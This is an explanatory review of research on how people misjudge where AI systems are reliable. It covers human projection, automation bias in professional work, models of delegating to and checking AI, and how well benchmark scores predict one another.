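People do expect AI to fail where humans would fail, though less strongly than they expect it of other people. Someone who can't do fractions probably can't do calculus, but it is sensible to infer the same about an AI only if fractions are also easier than calculus for the AI.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, named the habit of expecting AI to fail where humans would *human projection*. In their experiments, first published in 2024, projection distorted both what people expected of an AI and which tasks they gave it. A later experiment found that mistakes on easy tasks put people off no more than mistakes on hard ones, but its design could easily have hidden a difference. How hard a task is for humans has also predicted other models' performance on other tasks better than it did in Dreyfuss and Raux's test.

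### Why an easy mistake looks worse than a hard one

Dreyfuss and Raux set out the reasoning in what they call the *ability model*. A person who reasons this way assumes that an AI has a single level of ability, θ, within a field such as mathematics, and that each task has a single level of difficulty, δ. The AI's chance of success is then

p(θ, δ)

which rises with ability and falls with difficulty. The model also assumes that some results reveal more than others. Almost anyone can do an easy task, so failing one suggests low ability. Few can do a hard task, so succeeding at one suggests high ability. Item response theory, which Kelly and colleagues applied to people's estimates, makes much the same assumptions.

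Suppose someone thinks that an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak, and expects these success rates:

| | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AI | 96% | 60% |
| Weak AI | 80% | 20% |

If the AI fails an easy problem, the chance that it is strong falls from 50% to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.20), or 17%. If it fails a hard problem, the chance falls only to 33%. Success on an easy problem raises the chance from 50% to 55%, and success on a hard one raises it to 75%.

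All of this is correct if the table is correct. Projection comes in when the person decides which problems count as hard. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that a person perceives as a mixture:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × (difficulty for humans) + (1 − λ) × (true difficulty for AI)

The degree of projection, λ, is 0 for someone who knows exactly what is hard for AI and 1 for someone who judges entirely by what is hard for humans. In the derivation, people have a vague impression of what is hard for AI and fill the gaps with what they know about humans. The vaguer their impression, the larger λ is.

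Now suppose that the AI's success has nothing to do with human difficulty. A strong AI solves 78% of both easy and hard problems and a weak one solves 50%, which are the averages of the two rows. A failure on either kind of problem should then lower the chance that the AI is strong to 31%. Someone who projects fully lowers it to 17% after an easy failure, which is too pessimistic about the AI's ability. But they still give the AI an 83% chance of solving the next easy problem and a 27% chance of solving a hard one, when the right figure is 59% for both. They therefore overestimate the AI on easy problems, the kind it just failed, and underestimate it on hard ones.

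### What people expected of ChatGPT

To test for projection, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for humans poorly predicted an AI's success. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics, ranging from fourth grade to high school. They measured human difficulty as the share of online test-takers who got a problem wrong, which ranged from 0% to 92%. They then gave each problem once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5.

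ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems and people solved 67%, but ChatGPT failed about a fifth of them at every level of human difficulty, so it did worse than people on the easy ones. Its success rate fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points for each extra point of human difficulty, with a standard error about as large, so the data are consistent with no relation or a weak one. The model is long out of date, and even at the time Dreyfuss and Raux did not claim the result described the best models.

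Next, 911 people estimated how likely ChatGPT was to solve each of ten problems from the set, and 222 others did the same for a randomly chosen test-taker. Everyone tried each problem first, which gave them a sense of how hard it was. Accurate estimates earned a small bonus. Neither group heard about the other.

| Whose success people estimated | Average estimate | Easiest problems | Hardest problems | Change per point of human difficulty |
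|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random test-taker | 64% | about 85% | about 30% | −0.65 points |
| ChatGPT | 80% | about 90% | about 65% | −0.32 points |

As problems got harder, people's estimates of ChatGPT's success rate fell about three times as fast as its actual success rate. People overestimated ChatGPT on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

The slope for ChatGPT is half the slope for humans. People might project only partly, or they might project fully but think that ChatGPT is better at mathematics than most people. Dreyfuss and Raux favour the second explanation, at least in part, because the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about human test-takers had a slope of −0.35, almost the same as ChatGPT's. But this comparison can't settle the matter, because anyone whose estimates are all close to 100% has little room for a steep slope, however they reason.

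The experiment also measured how people reacted to a single answer. Participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, saw how it had done on a different problem, and then revised their estimate. The difficulty of the problem they saw mattered more when ChatGPT had solved it than when it had failed. The fitted slopes imply that a success on a hard problem raised estimates by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one, while a failure on an easy problem lowered them by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

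### Using AI for everything or for nothing

Projection could matter most when people decide how to divide work. Dreyfuss and Raux consider a firm with one task that humans find easy and one that they find hard, either of which it can give to humans or to an AI. The firm knows how good humans are at each task, but it learns about the AI only from the work the AI does. They ask which divisions of work can last, meaning that the firm has no reason to change them after drawing the best conclusion its beliefs allow from the results it sees. Economists call this a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

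A firm that projects fully will not keep using the AI for only one of the tasks, even when that is the most profitable choice. If the firm tries the AI on the hard task and it does better than humans, the firm concludes that the AI has more ability. In the ability model, more ability means more success at everything, so the firm gives it the easy task too. If the AI does worse than humans on the hard task, the firm concludes that it has less ability and stops using it for both tasks.

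A firm that never uses the AI can always continue that way, because it never sees evidence against its low opinion of the AI. A firm that uses the AI for everything can continue if the AI's results on the two tasks, taken together, suggest more ability than humans have, which can happen even when the AI is worse than humans at one of them. In an extension where the technology improves over time, the firm adopts AI too late and then uses it for too much.

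Dreyfuss and Raux tested a version of this with their mathematics problems. Humans solved 78% of the "blue" problems and 23% of the "green" ones, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to give blue problems to humans and green ones to the AI. In each of 60 rounds, participants assigned a problem to a human or the AI and saw whether their choice solved it. They then decided who should do ten more problems of each colour. For 59 participants, the AI was called "Morgan" and had a human-like logo, and its answers appeared as if someone were typing them. For 58 others, it was a "black box", which the researchers described without any reference to a person.

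With Morgan, 34% of participants ended up using the AI for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% with the black box. Fewer participants made the best choice with Morgan (55%) than with the black box (73%). A human-like appearance seems to have made people more likely to conclude that an AI better at hard problems must also be better at easy ones.

Even so, most of the people who worked with Morgan chose the division of labour that a full projector could not sustain. After 60 rounds, they must have been judging the two kinds of problem at least partly on their separate records. Those who used the AI for everything did only slightly worse than the best policy would. At the success rates above, they could expect 13.2 correct answers out of 20, compared with 14.4 for the best policy and 10.1 for using humans throughout.

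The evidence for better choices comes from a small follow-up sample. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black box also made participants less likely to use the AI for everything, but no more likely to make the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that many of those participants had not realized which colour was harder, so in the follow-up they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school". The black box also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, which alone could have reduced adoption. After adjusting for those expectations, people who saw the black box were still about 20 percentage points less likely to use the AI for everything.

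### Mistakes that no person would make

People may also judge a mistake by whether a sensible person could have made it. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a stock of human-checked answers instead of writing its own, and when it fails, it usually gives a good answer to a different question.

The researchers searched real conversations for pairs in which two users asked the same thing and got equally useless answers, but one answer was a much more understandable mistake. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to put the seat in the car is as useless as advice on baby food brands. But a person could have misheard the question as being about where to put the seat, so the baby food answer is much stranger.

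In the experiment, 905 parents and expectant parents read three good answers from Dewey followed by two bad ones. Half saw understandable versions of the bad answers and half saw strange ones. The strange answers reduced people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more, and their trust by 75% more, than the understandable ones did. When offered a link to either Dewey or a collection of parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen strange answers chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (only about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) used Dewey.

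This is good evidence that strange mistakes put people off. It is less clear whether people were wrong to react that way. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that Dewey was accurate overall despite its odd failures. But the participants did not know how Dewey worked, and a chatbot that confuses car seats with baby food might well be worse than average. Finding out would require comparing many chatbots to see whether the ones that make strange mistakes also make more mistakes.

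### An experiment in which easy mistakes did no extra harm

If people expect AI to fail where humans would fail, mistakes on easy tasks should make them less willing to use an AI than mistakes on hard tasks do. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) predicted this effect but did not find it in a preregistered experiment with 577 American adults.

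Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, ranging from a chain of three boxes to seven boxes with a fork. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents. A random price decided whether a bid was high enough, so participants did best by bidding what they thought the chance was worth.

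More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. It mattered little whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams, with bids averaging 23 cents after easy ones and 25 after hard ones. The estimated difference was about 1 cent, with a standard error of 1 cent, and was not significant. It was no larger after several errors.

Two other results do point towards projection. In survey answers, people judged AI slightly less useful to them after easy errors than after hard ones. And among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who had seen five easy errors bid significantly less than those who had seen five hard ones. The second result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirming in a new experiment.

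Anthis and colleagues explain the main result by separating two properties of the boundary between what an AI can and cannot do. *Alignment* is how well the boundary matches what the user expected, and *clarity* is how certain the user is about where it lies. A calculator's abilities are nothing like a person's, since it is superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but people don't find it confusing. In the experiment, the diagrams appeared in order of difficulty and all the errors fell at one end, so both error patterns were easy to see. People may not mind an odd boundary once they know where it is. To test this, Anthis and colleagues propose making errors depend on something hard to notice, such as unusual characters in the labels.

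That may be right, but there is a simpler possible explanation under the ability model. Participants who saw the tool fail at easy diagrams also saw it succeed at hard ones, and the successes may have offset the failures. In the example with the strong and weak AI, the chance that the AI is strong is 37.5% whether it fails the easy problem and solves the hard one or does the reverse. In the Rasch model, the simplest standard version of the ability model, only the number of correct answers matters when everyone sees the same tasks. Someone who projected completely could therefore have made the same average bid in both conditions. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants saw only one answer, so no other answer could offset it.

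The experiment might also have missed a small effect. A 5-point difference in confidence, like the one Dreyfuss and Raux found for failures, is worth 2.5 cents when the reward is 50 cents. The results of Anthis and colleagues do not rule out a difference that small, and they planned their sample to detect one of about 5 cents. Bids also responded only weakly to performance. An increase from one error in ten to five in ten should have lowered the tool's value by 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6 cents, perhaps because participants had to write the prompts themselves and doubted their own part in the result.

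A better test would compare bids for simple and complex new diagrams. After watching the tool fail only on simple diagrams, people who project would still bid less for complex diagrams than for simple ones, while people who had learned the pattern would bid more.

### Projecting choices onto AI

People also expect an AI to choose as humans do when there is no right answer. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026), 300 people made economic choices, such as how much to bet or to share with a stranger, and then predicted what OpenAI's GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate, 57% of people cooperated. The average prediction was that GPT-4o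 would cooperate 51% of the time, but it did so 10% of the time.

Individuals also projected their own preferences onto GPT-4o. Someone who gave a stranger 10 more of their 100 tokens than average predicted that GPT-4o would give about 3.5 more. In a second experiment, people did this to a similar degree when predicting other people's choices, and those with more experience of AI were not noticeably less prone to it. These results concern preferences, so they do not show what people believe about an AI's skills, but they make it less likely that projection happens only with mathematics problems.

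### Do models now fail where people fail?

How much projection misleads people depends on how closely difficulty for humans matches difficulty for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux found almost no match for one model on one test, but later studies mostly find a moderate one. *RIDE* (2025) reports a rank correlation of −0.52 between mathematics problems' rated difficulty for humans and a group of language models' average accuracy on them. *HUME* (2025) compares people and models across 19 combinations of task and language and finds an average correlation of 0.52 between their scores, with 0.47 for GPT-5. The *HUME* correlations are between scores on whole tasks, so a user can't predict from them which questions a model will get wrong.

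More recent evidence comes from a set of 200 Dutch word puzzles by van Noord and Voors (2026), in *The Shared Word*. Each puzzle gives three clues to different meanings of one word. Three people attempted each puzzle, so the results show how well models do on puzzles that none, some or all of them solved:

| Model | No one solved it | One did | Two did | All three did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 31.8% | 45.4% | 62.6% | 78.1% |
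| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 72.5% | 90.4% | 93.4% | 95.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, solved most of the 43 puzzles that no person solved. Someone who assumed that it could not do what people cannot do would have badly underestimated it. But its errors were still mostly where people would expect them, since those 43 puzzles are about a fifth of the total and account for just over half of its errors.

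Measured in odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), the newer model's success tracked human difficulty about as closely as the older model's. Each model's odds of success were between seven and eight times higher on puzzles that all three people solved than on puzzles that none did. The gap in success rate between the easiest and hardest puzzles halved, from 46 points for the older model to 23 for the newer one, but mostly because a model that solves nearly everything has little room for a gap.

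People and models probably find the same puzzles hard for the same reasons. Van Noord and Voors found that puzzles with common words as answers were easier for both. When the reasons differ, people and models can struggle with different questions. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of earlier studies in which language models graded pupils' short answers, finds that the questions on which human graders disagreed were not reliably the ones that models graded badly. Human graders disagree when an answer or the marking scheme is ambiguous, but the paper attributes many of the models' errors to things like children's spelling.

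Greater ability does not generally seem to make models less like people. *CogGym* (2026), which repeats psychology experiments on AI models, reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave more human-like responses in experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to people's. The correlation was .72, with a wide margin of error (.19 to .93). The match with people's responses was worst for physical reasoning from images and video. Asking a model what people find difficult is also not a reliable substitute for testing people. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports that larger models' estimates of how hard students find a question tend to agree with one another rather than with the students' results.

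A correlation of about .5 justifies some projection, just as true halo justifies some inference from one skill to another. If a problem is 2 standard deviations harder than average for people, a reasonable first guess is that it is about 1 standard deviation harder than average for a model. Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection a bias. Human difficulty gives a person who knows little about an AI a starting point, and learning the AI's success rate on every kind of task from scratch would be slow. Projection becomes a mistake when people keep relying on human difficulty after the AI's own record on a kind of task has shown it to be a poor guide, as about a third of the people who worked with Morgan apparently did.

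## What happens at work when people misjudge where AI is reliable?

When people rely on an AI for a task that it gets wrong, they often do worse than they would have done alone. Most of the experiments described so far tested members of the public, but other researchers have tested consultants, doctors and recruiters on tasks much like their usual work, and found that bad advice from an AI made their work worse. It is harder to tell why. Someone may be wrong about where the AI is reliable, may know its limits but not check its work, or may check it and miss the error. All three lead to the same bad result but need different remedies.

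### An experiment with 758 consultants

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the phrase "jagged technological frontier". The experiment tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, a management consulting firm. The AI was the April 2023 version of GPT-4.

Each consultant did a baseline task without AI, then a similar task from one of two projects. For the second task, the researchers randomly assigned people to work without AI, to use GPT-4, or to use GPT-4 after receiving videos and documents on how to prompt it. Performance could affect the consultants' bonuses, so they had a reason to try.

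In one project, 385 consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market. The project's 18 tasks included proposing ideas, dividing customers into groups and writing a press release. The researchers checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do such tasks well from simple prompts.

The other 373 consultants had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but notes from interviews with company insiders included details that changed the answer. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if a consultant simply gave it the instructions and files.

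| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe project: quality (1 to 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe project: tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe project: time to reach the last task | 84 min | 61 min | 65 min |
| Brand case: correct answers | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: time spent | 38 min | 31 min | 26 min |
| Brand case: how coherent and persuasive (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

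On the shoe project, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks than those without it, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders scored about 30% higher. On the brand case, the consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to choose the right brand.

The consultants' AI-assisted wrong answers were also convincing. Graders who did not know which brand was right gave them roughly 7 out of 10 for coherence and persuasiveness, while right answers from consultants without AI averaged 6. A manager who judged the recommendations by how well they were argued would therefore have tended to prefer the wrong ones.

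On the brand case, consultants who received the prompting overview did about 11 points worse than those who had only GPT-4, although a gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the overview had no effect. They also spent about five minutes less on the case, a difference less likely to be due to chance. On the shoe project, the overview slightly improved the quality of the work. Brief training may therefore teach people to get more out of an AI without teaching them when to ignore it, and may make them more willing to accept what it writes. The overview covered how to use GPT-4 effectively, so the result is not evidence against training that focuses on an AI's weaknesses.

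### What the experiment cannot show

The researchers chose the brand case to defeat GPT-4, so it was not typical consulting work. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, explained in the newsletter One Useful Thing that they used GPT-4's blind spots to find a problem it would answer wrongly but convincingly, and that this was difficult. The 19-point fall shows how much using GPT-4 hurt consultants' performance on that one case. A firm cannot use it to estimate how often its staff will meet such cases or how much their performance will fall on average. A newer model might solve the case.

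The experiment varied only whether consultants had GPT-4 and the overview, so it did not isolate their beliefs as the cause of the failure. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, 2026) attributes the failure to over-reliance on the AI's output. But consultants who followed GPT-4 to the wrong brand may have been confident that it was right. They may also have had doubts but not reread the interviews, or reread them and missed the important details.

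The result also does not show halo error. No consultant worked on both projects, so those who failed the brand case had not just watched GPT-4 succeed at the other project's 18 tasks. Many had presumably used ChatGPT before, but the researchers did not control what they had seen it do.

A follow-up experiment could give everyone the brand case and randomly choose who first sees GPT-4 do well on the shoe tasks. If that group followed GPT-4's advice more often than the others, halo error would be part of the explanation. Another group could be told in advance that GPT-4 tends to miss details in interview notes. If that group's answers were still worse than those of consultants without AI, wrong beliefs about GPT-4 could not fully explain the problem.

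### Automation bias

Psychologists were studying this kind of mistake long before language models. *Automation bias* means relying on what an automated aid reports, or fails to report, instead of checking other evidence. An *error of commission* is acting on wrong advice, as when a doctor prescribes the wrong dose because the software recommended it. An *error of omission* is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a doctor overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs because the software gave no warning. A single chatbot answer can cause both errors. In the brand case, GPT-4 recommended the wrong brand and left out the details that would have exposed the mistake.

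In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) review research on automation bias and on complacency, the failure to monitor an automated system closely enough. Complacency occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. They conclude that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. In *Automation bias*, a review focused on health care, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) note that systems that advise doctors usually improve performance overall, but that people often fail to recognize the new errors these systems introduce.

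Some measures seem to reduce automation bias without eliminating it. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in hiring, describes several experiments in flight simulators. Holding people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy reduced the bias, and people who had learned about it and been urged to verify the system did better than those who had not. Having a crew make the decisions did not help.

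A randomized trial from the summer of 2025 tested whether doctors trained in AI were still vulnerable to a language model's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors had access to the original recommendations, while the other half had access to a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

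Doctors given the original recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors whose recommendations contained planted errors. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second. After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14 percentage points for reasoning and 18 for first-choice diagnosis. These figures appear to be averages over all six cases. If so, and if the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the differences on those cases were about twice as large.

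The trial shows that an AI's mistakes can deprive patients of the benefit of good advice, even when their doctors have had training. It does not prove automation bias, because no group worked without AI. The comparison group had unaltered advice on every case, so a doctor who recognized and ignored every planted error would still have had less help, and might have scored lower for that reason alone.

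*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals. Wrong advice from an AI made them significantly less accurate than they were without it.

Experiments with planted errors cannot show how often doctors go wrong in practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) looked for signs of automation bias in real clinics by comparing notes from doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes from doctors who did not. A classifier could tell the two sets of notes apart barely better than chance, which suggests that doctors were not simply copying the chatbot's assessments. But the notes would also look alike if the doctors had paid the chatbot little attention, and the comparison does not show whether they would have caught a serious mistake.

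### Wrong beliefs about where AI helps

The evidence of wrong beliefs is clearer for much simpler work. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,691 people on small tasks, such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medallist. On average, people predicted that a chatbot would save them 56 seconds per task. It saved about 8 seconds, which was not statistically significant. On the easier tasks, it slowed them down by 10 seconds, because writing a prompt and reading the answer took longer than doing the work.

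Using the chatbot did not correct the belief. The researchers had some people do two tasks with AI and others do them alone, then let everyone choose whether to use AI for later tasks. Those who had used AI chose it for 45% of the later tasks, compared with 28% for the others, and were less likely to think the tasks would be faster without it.

These beliefs concern speed rather than accuracy, and the researchers did not time the people who made the predictions. The results are still a reason to doubt that workers will learn where AI helps just by using it. Someone who does a task with AI does not see how long it would have taken without AI, and a consultant who accepts a wrong recommendation may never find out.

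People can also underuse an AI. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors who could use a language model had a median score of 76%, hardly better than the 74% of those who could not. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors may have underestimated the model, perhaps because they had seen it fail at something else. Others may have asked it poor questions. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

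### Correct beliefs without checking

Even someone who knows exactly how reliable an AI is may let its mistakes through, because checking takes effort. Before the consultants' study, its first author developed a model of this problem and tested it on recruiters. In the model that Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, sets out, a recruiter can either accept an AI's recommendation or pay a cost, C, to investigate the candidate, which always leads to the right decision. A right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth 0. If P is the probability that the AI is right, accepting its recommendation is worth P and investigating is worth 1 − C. The recruiter therefore investigates only if:

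P < 1 − C

Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, and the effort of investigating a candidate, C, is 0.2. With an AI that has a 75% chance of being right about each candidate, the recruiter investigates everyone and makes no mistakes. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, the recruiter investigates no one and is wrong about 15% of candidates. The better AI leads to worse decisions, even though the recruiter has no false beliefs. The recruiter gains 0.85 per candidate instead of 0.80, while the employer bears the loss from the mistakes.

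To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each review 44 job applications and decide whether each applicant was good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so each decision had a right answer. Dell'Acqua randomly gave each recruiter either no AI or an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or 100% of the time.

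Recruiters read in the instructions how accurate their AI was. They also reviewed eight practice applications with its help and learned after each one whether they had decided correctly. Eight applications are too few to distinguish 75% accuracy from 85%, so they must have learned how accurate the AI was mostly from the instructions.

Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI followed its advice more often, spent less time on each application and were slightly less accurate than those with the 75% accurate AI. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's results that recruiters made the right decision about 72% of the time without AI, 75% with the weaker AI and 74% with the better one. Both AIs therefore helped, although Mollick wrongly reports in his newsletter that recruiters with the better AI did worse than those with none.

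The one-point gap between the two AIs is weak evidence that a better AI makes decisions worse. It is significant only on a measure that also counts how confident recruiters were in each decision. Collins suspects that the gap would not replicate and points out that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. Recruiters were told the company was "very pleased" with the candidates chosen by one AI and only "pleased" with those chosen by the other. The difference in time is more convincing. People seem to take less care when they have good reason to think an AI is better, but the experiment doesn't show how much this harms their decisions.

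### Checking without the skill to spot the error

The recruiters also failed in a way that more care might not have fixed. On its own, the better AI would have been right about 85% of the time, but recruiters who used it were right only 74% of the time. Each decision was a yes or a no, so overruling a wrong recommendation made the decision right, and overruling a right one made it wrong. For accuracy to fall by 11 points, recruiters must have overruled about 11 more right recommendations than wrong ones in every 100 decisions. Recruiters with the weaker AI overruled about as many right recommendations as wrong ones.

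Recruiters with the better AI would have done best to accept everything it recommended. They were told how accurate it was overall, but they could not reliably tell when to overrule it, because it is difficult to judge someone's mathematical ability from a job application. Checking harder would have helped only if it had made them better at recognizing wrong recommendations.

A study of 27 radiologists suggests that experience can help people judge where AI is reliable. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine, describes how the radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

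| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right, but a large difference when it was wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists gave a wrong rating more than half the time in those cases. Ten correct suggestions in a row had given them a mistaken idea of how reliable the system was, so lack of skill was probably not the only reason for their errors.

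Many errors are also hard to detect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check independently, and that non-specialists and junior trainees are more likely to agree with wrong output. Explanations from the AI do not reliably help, and sometimes make people trust wrong recommendations more.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, built a model that includes both the cost of checking and the skill of the person who does it. A worker can do a task alone or give it to an AI and check the result. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task themselves. The chance that a delegated task ends up right is:

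p_a + (1 − p_a) × φ × p_w

Here p_a is the chance that the AI gets the task right, p_w is the chance that the worker does, and φ is the chance that the worker notices an error by the AI. In the paper's main example, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. If the worker never notices an error, 65% of delegated tasks are done correctly. If the worker notices half of the errors, the figure rises to 78%. The worker has to notice at least 38% of the AI's errors for the work to be as accurate as it was without AI.

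Workers who fall short of that may still delegate, because it saves them effort and their employer bears much of the losses from mistakes. In the model, a small change in a worker's skill can make them switch suddenly from doing every task by hand to delegating every task. Human projection can also produce all-or-nothing use of AI, but in the model this can happen without any false belief. If workers also overestimate the AI, they delegate even more, and their work gets worse in a wider range of cases.

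Huang and colleagues applied their model to the records of one clinician who examined 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician alone got 17 completely right, and the AI alone got 14. With the AI's help, the clinician got 15 completely right and took about two thirds as long as when working alone. Their model implies that the clinician noticed about 9% of the AI's errors and would have needed to notice about 28% to do as well as without its help. But that estimate depends on a difference of a single case, and Huang and colleagues present it as an illustration rather than a test of their theory.

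Under the model, employers also have reason to consider who does the checking. Paying people for visible checks leads more of them to check, but this helps less if they are bad at finding errors. A better AI can even make poor checkers' work worse, because they may delegate tasks that they still do better themselves. Once the AI is at least as accurate as the worker at a task, delegating the task no longer lowers the chance of a right answer, however poor the worker is at checking.

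## How much does a model's score on one skill really tell you about another?

A model's score on one benchmark usually predicts its rank on other well-known benchmarks well, even in quite different subjects. Much of the correlation between skills is therefore real (true halo), and evaluators are often right to generalize. But the published correlations probably overstate how well one score predicts another among models of the same generation, and they cover only skills that have benchmarks.

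### How closely benchmark scores correlate

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated rank correlations between models' scores on different benchmarks. A rank correlation is 1 when the models rank in the same order on both benchmarks and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Across 17 benchmarks (15 according to Epoch's description of its method), the median correlation was 0.73. Epoch also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories.

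The small difference between 0.79 and 0.68 is the best evidence for generalizing from one skill to another. A coding test predicts a model's score on a mathematics test nearly as well as it predicts the score on another coding test. If models' skills were separate, it would predict the mathematics score badly.

A correlation of 0.73 still leaves a lot of uncertainty. Take the earlier example of a model that is 2 standard deviations above average in coding, but suppose that coding and legal drafting correlate at 0.73 instead of 0.6. If 0.73 is treated as an ordinary correlation r and the scores follow a normal curve, the best estimate for drafting and the spread of actual scores around it are:

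estimate = r × 2 = 1.46

spread = √(1 − r²) = √(1 − 0.73²) ≈ 0.68

An evaluator who knew nothing about the model's coding would face a spread of 1, so the coding score removes only about a third of the uncertainty. The model is very likely to be better than average at drafting, but there is a one in four chance that it is less than 1 standard deviation above average. (Treating a rank correlation as an ordinary one makes little difference here. For normally distributed scores, a rank correlation of 0.73 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.75.)

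More tests help, but only up to a point. If every pair of skills correlates at r, the correlation between the average of n tests and one further skill is:

r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)r)

With five tests and r = 0.73, the correlation is 0.82, which reduces the spread to 0.57. With an unlimited number of tests, the correlation approaches √r, or 0.85, and the spread never falls below 0.52. The first few tests therefore provide most of the reduction. General testing cannot remove the remaining uncertainty, which concerns whatever is specific to drafting.

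### One dimension behind many scores

Principal component analysis is another way to measure how much skills have in common. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and finds the weighted sum of the benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. This sum is the first component. The second component is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. If ten benchmarks had nothing in common, each component would account for about a tenth of the variation, whereas if all ten always rose and fell together, the first component would account for all of it.

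For AI benchmarks, the first component was large in all four of these studies. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that it accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh's *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used factor analysis, a closely related method, on 156 models and ten benchmarks, and found that a single factor accounted for 75%. Shi, Lin and colleagues' *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found a similar share for models tested as agents, which use tools and work through tasks in many steps. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found the lowest share, about half, after filling in many missing scores.

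| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variation on the main dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Shi and colleagues | 8 | 54 | 74% |
| Epoch AI | those with 8 or more scores | those created since 2023 | about 50% |

These shares follow largely from the correlations. If every pair of K benchmarks correlates at r, the first principal component accounts for (1 + (K − 1)r) / K of the variation. With ten benchmarks and r = 0.73, that is 76%. So the factor studies confirm the pattern with other models and benchmarks, but they are not a separate argument for generalizing.

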